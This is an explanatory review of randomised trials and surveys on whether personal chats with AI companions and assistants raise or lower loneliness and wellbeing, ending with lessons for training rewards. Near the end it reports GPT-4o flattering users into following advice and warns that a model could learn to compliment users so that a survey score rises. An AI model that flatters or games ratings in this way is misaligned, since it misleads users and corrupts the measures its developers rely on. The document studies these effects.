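Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. By the end, the people who had been asked to talk to an AI were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others, and they ate more dinners alone.

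In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers committed to their measures and analysis in advance. They also set out opposing predictions, that the conversations would help people express their worries or would encourage them to brood. They planned to compare people by assigned group, including those who ignored the instruction, so that the AI group wouldn't be limited to the people most willing to take part. They expected about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. In a sample that large, an effect can be statistically significant but too small for most people to notice.

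However, the trial couldn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of being told to talk about feelings every day. People might brood just as much if they had to write about their feelings in a notebook, and the trial had no diary-keeping group to test this. People who confide in an AI because a researcher asked them to may also react differently from people who want to. And since the researchers never saw the conversations, they can't tell which replies caused the harm.

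*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for an app called Flourish. The app's AI coach, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests an exercise, such as listing three good things, complimenting someone or walking in nature. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the app or join a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among students with the app. Their scores on a flourishing questionnaire stayed steady, while the other students' scores fell slightly. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

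Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other authors, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no such interests. If the app had no effect, each of the significant trends would have had a 1 to 4% chance of appearing at least as strong as it did. The main table contains eleven such tests, and a strict correction for that number would leave none of the trends significant. The gap in positive feelings at six weeks is stronger evidence. But students on the waiting list knew they were going without the app, so any friendly app with regular check-ins might have done as well.

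What the AI did could explain the two results, since Sunnie urges users to do things with other people, whereas the French participants only had to talk about themselves. But the trials also differed in age group, country, length and who stood to gain from a good result. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to the two kinds of AI could show which difference mattered.

Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI for either one day or fourteen. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the fourteen-day group relative to the one-day group, and by 0.16 two weeks after the trial. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Even so, 42% of the written comments on their social lives described little or no change.

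The researchers found no clear effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing, but they may have missed a small one. They had planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. At the last survey, they estimated a gain of 0.08 in emotional state, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.22, so mood may have improved as much as loneliness did, or not at all.

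People also knew which group they were in, and the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. This may be why 86% of the fourteen-day group finished the trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Correcting for the dropouts gave similar results. Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but ChatGPT's records showed no clear difference. Only 326 people shared these records, so a real difference could have been missed. But some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and they could have done the same when asked about loneliness.

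### AI compared with a person or a diary

Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which talking to a warm, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a useless one had none. People who talked to the empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

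UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a longer trial with less encouraging results. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a student they didn't know, chatting with an AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, but by only about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

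Students did report fewer negative feelings after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so it would have scored higher on a rubric that rewarded expressions of empathy, even though the human partners were the ones who made students less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that students need to give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot doesn't need any.

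With about 100 students per group, the trial can't rule out that Sam was moderately better or worse than the journal. First-year students are also surrounded by people to befriend, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions might help more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov notes that a New York programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot reported a fall in loneliness. But loneliness also fell among the students on the Flourish waiting list, who had no app, so a fall alone isn't evidence that an AI caused it.

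### People who chose their own habits

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to years of AI companionship. Surveys can cover longer periods and heavier use, but they make it harder to separate cause from effect.

In August 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study of users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. The word "worsen" implies causation, which this association can't establish, since people may turn to a companion because they already feel bad.

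Following users over time helps a little with this problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and the analysis linked this to less contact with other people. But a divorce or a move to a new city in the meantime could cause the companionship, the lower wellbeing and the reduced contact. The researchers also had to correct for the 63% who didn't return, and any such correction depends on assumptions about those people.

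In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use didn't significantly predict any change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The choice of measure therefore affects whether a developer sees evidence that chatbots harm people or that lonely people turn to chatbots.

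Anthropic's study of Claude users has no comparison group either. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026, questioned 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of how they used Claude. Participants rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Just under 70% said their lives were going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public. That is mildly reassuring, but Claude users may differ from the public in age, income or health, and might have scored higher without Claude.

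Huxiu reports that how much people used Claude.ai had almost no relation to their wellbeing, but that people who said they used AI on purpose and could control their use scored higher on all four measures. The strongest correlation was 0.36, with self-knowledge. But the same people described both their AI use and their wellbeing. Someone who feels in control of her life will probably say that she controls her AI use and that she knows herself well, even if neither has affected the other.

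Capability was the only one of the four measures to change significantly, falling from an average of 4.21 to 4.12. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. In that group, 25% reported that some of their skills had declined, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over. Yet 80% of those interviewed about their skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one. People could have gained skills and still felt less capable, since 69% of the new skills involved relying on AI. The fall in capability is worth investigating, but young people may have felt less capable for other reasons, such as a hard search for a first job. The study can't rule these out because it had no comparison group of similar people who don't use AI.

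### The results side by side

| Study | Randomised? | Comparison | Main measures | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Yes | Chat about hobbies with the same AI | One score from ten questionnaires | One chat, then 2–3 weeks | 0.09 lower just after advice, no difference later |
| MIT and OpenAI trial | Yes | Other versions of the chatbot | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use | 4 weeks | No significant differences between versions |
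| Fréget and colleagues | Yes | Life as usual | Loneliness, life satisfaction, affect, meals alone | 28 days | Worse with daily personal chats |
| Cachia and colleagues | Yes | Waiting list | Affect, loneliness, flourishing, symptoms | 6 weeks | Small gains with the app, none in negative affect or symptoms |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | One day without AI | Loneliness, emotional state, wellbeing | 14 days, then 2 weeks | Less lonely without AI, no clear change in the others |
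| UBC Psychology | Yes | Texting a student, or a journal | Loneliness, daily mood | 2 weeks | Better mood than with a journal, but no less lonely |
| Stanford HAI | No | Companion users with different habits | Wellbeing | Single survey | Lower among isolated users who sought support |
| *Living with AI Companions* | No | Companion users with different habits | Wellbeing, human contact | About a year | Lower with sustained companionship |
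| *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* | No | People with different levels of chatbot use | Two measures of loneliness | 12 months | Depends on the measure |
| Anthropic | No | Claude users with different habits | Satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge, relationships | 6 months | Higher with deliberate use; capability fell slightly overall |

How helpful the chatbot Sam looks depends on the comparison group. Loneliness fell by about 2% among students who talked to it, so a company that looked only at its own users could advertise a chatbot that reduces loneliness. But Sam did no better than the journal, and it appears to have helped less than texting another student. The fair comparison depends on what a user would otherwise do with the time, which will differ between a student in a hall of residence and a housebound widow.

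The choice of measure also matters, partly because the accounts of wellbeing disagree. An objective-list theorist could say, based on the trial by Zhao and colleagues, that giving up AI did people good because they spent more time with others. A hedonist couldn't reach a verdict, because the trial doesn't show whether people felt better. Similarly, the Flourish app looks useful if a company measures positive feelings, but not if it measures depression. A developer should name its main measure before a trial, as Fréget and colleagues did, because once it has the results it can nearly always find a measure on which its product did well.

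Effects on wellbeing can disappear or emerge in the weeks after an intervention ends. The drop in wellbeing after personal advice disappeared within three weeks. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks felt no more competent or autonomous at the end of the break, but two weeks later they scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on each. Because these effects appeared late and among many measures, they need to be replicated. If these effects are real, a developer who stopped measuring on the last day of the break would have missed them.

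### Whether immediate reactions predict later wellbeing

In several of these trials, participants' average immediate reaction was a poor guide to how they were doing later. The French participants rated their conversations as pleasant on average, yet ended the month lonelier than the control group. The students felt better after talking to Sam but were no less lonely than the students who kept a journal. The people who felt worse just after taking advice from GPT-4o were doing as well as the controls a few weeks later.

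In the advice trial, participants rated how valuable, concrete and safe the advice was straight after the conversation. Once the researchers accounted for people's stated intention to follow the advice, none of these ratings was clearly related to whether they did. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more likely to follow it when GPT-4o flattered them more, so developers can't treat the fact that people followed advice as proof that it was good either.

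These results are strong evidence against treating enjoyment as a sign that an AI is good for people overall, but weaker evidence against using ratings to choose between two replies. Suppose an evening's chat with an AI replaces a phone call to a friend that would have added 2 points to the user's wellbeing. A good chat adds 1 point and a poor one adds none. Users who rate the good chat higher are right, and training on their ratings will improve the chats. But even the best chats will leave users 1 point worse off than the call would have, and comparing replies will not reveal that loss.

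To find out whether the replies people rate higher are also better for their wellbeing, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions of an AI and record both their early ratings and their later wellbeing. The three-week sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes close, but it compared only three versions, too few to show how well ratings predict wellbeing in general.

### Which results could guide training

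In the advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues randomly varied whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete actions, and whether the model was given personal details such as the user's age and questionnaire answers. Only the personal details affected wellbeing. People who received personalised advice scored 0.05 higher on wellbeing at the follow-up than people who received other advice, and 77.7% of them followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of the others.

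This gives some support for training a model to consider a user's circumstances before advising her. But personalised advice only brought people level with the controls who had talked about hobbies. GPT-4o received users' details in advance, and a model that has to ask for them might irritate people. Personalisation also makes bad advice more persuasive. Since the researchers tested several instructions and outcomes, a developer should repeat the comparison with its own model before basing a reward on an effect this small.

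Researchers can also vary the strength of a trait, as a drug trial varies the dose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal representations to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then randomly assigned people to different strengths. A developer could use this method to find out how much relationship-seeking is too much before training a model to have a particular level of it. But according to Zhao and colleagues, both this study and the sycophancy trial found little evidence that psychological wellbeing changed over a few weeks. The best level may therefore be hard to identify without thousands of users per version, the number needed to detect small effects.

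The trials that compare AI with life as usual are more useful for designing products than for scoring replies. The French result is a good reason not to prompt users to confide in a chatbot every day as a cure for loneliness, but it doesn't show what the chatbot should say to someone who confides in it anyway. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants should encourage contact between people. For example, a model asked for a family recipe could mention that the user's aunt might know it. Some users would call the aunt and others would be annoyed. A developer could test this by giving the suggestion to a random half of willing users and asking both halves about their social lives a month later.

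Developers shouldn't turn the associations in the surveys of Claude and Character.AI users into rewards. If a developer rewarded replies that led users to describe their AI use as deliberate, the model could learn to compliment people on how thoughtfully they use it, which would improve their answers without changing their habits. Penalizing long sessions would be no safer. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who used AI for longer each day gained no more from giving it up than lighter users did. If heavy users do worse because they were lonely to begin with, a model trained to cut their sessions short would turn away the people who most need a good reply.

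Developers can still use the associations to decide what to investigate. If young users feel less capable after six months, or isolated people confide in an AI companion more and more, staff have a reason to interview users, read conversations with their permission, and run a trial.
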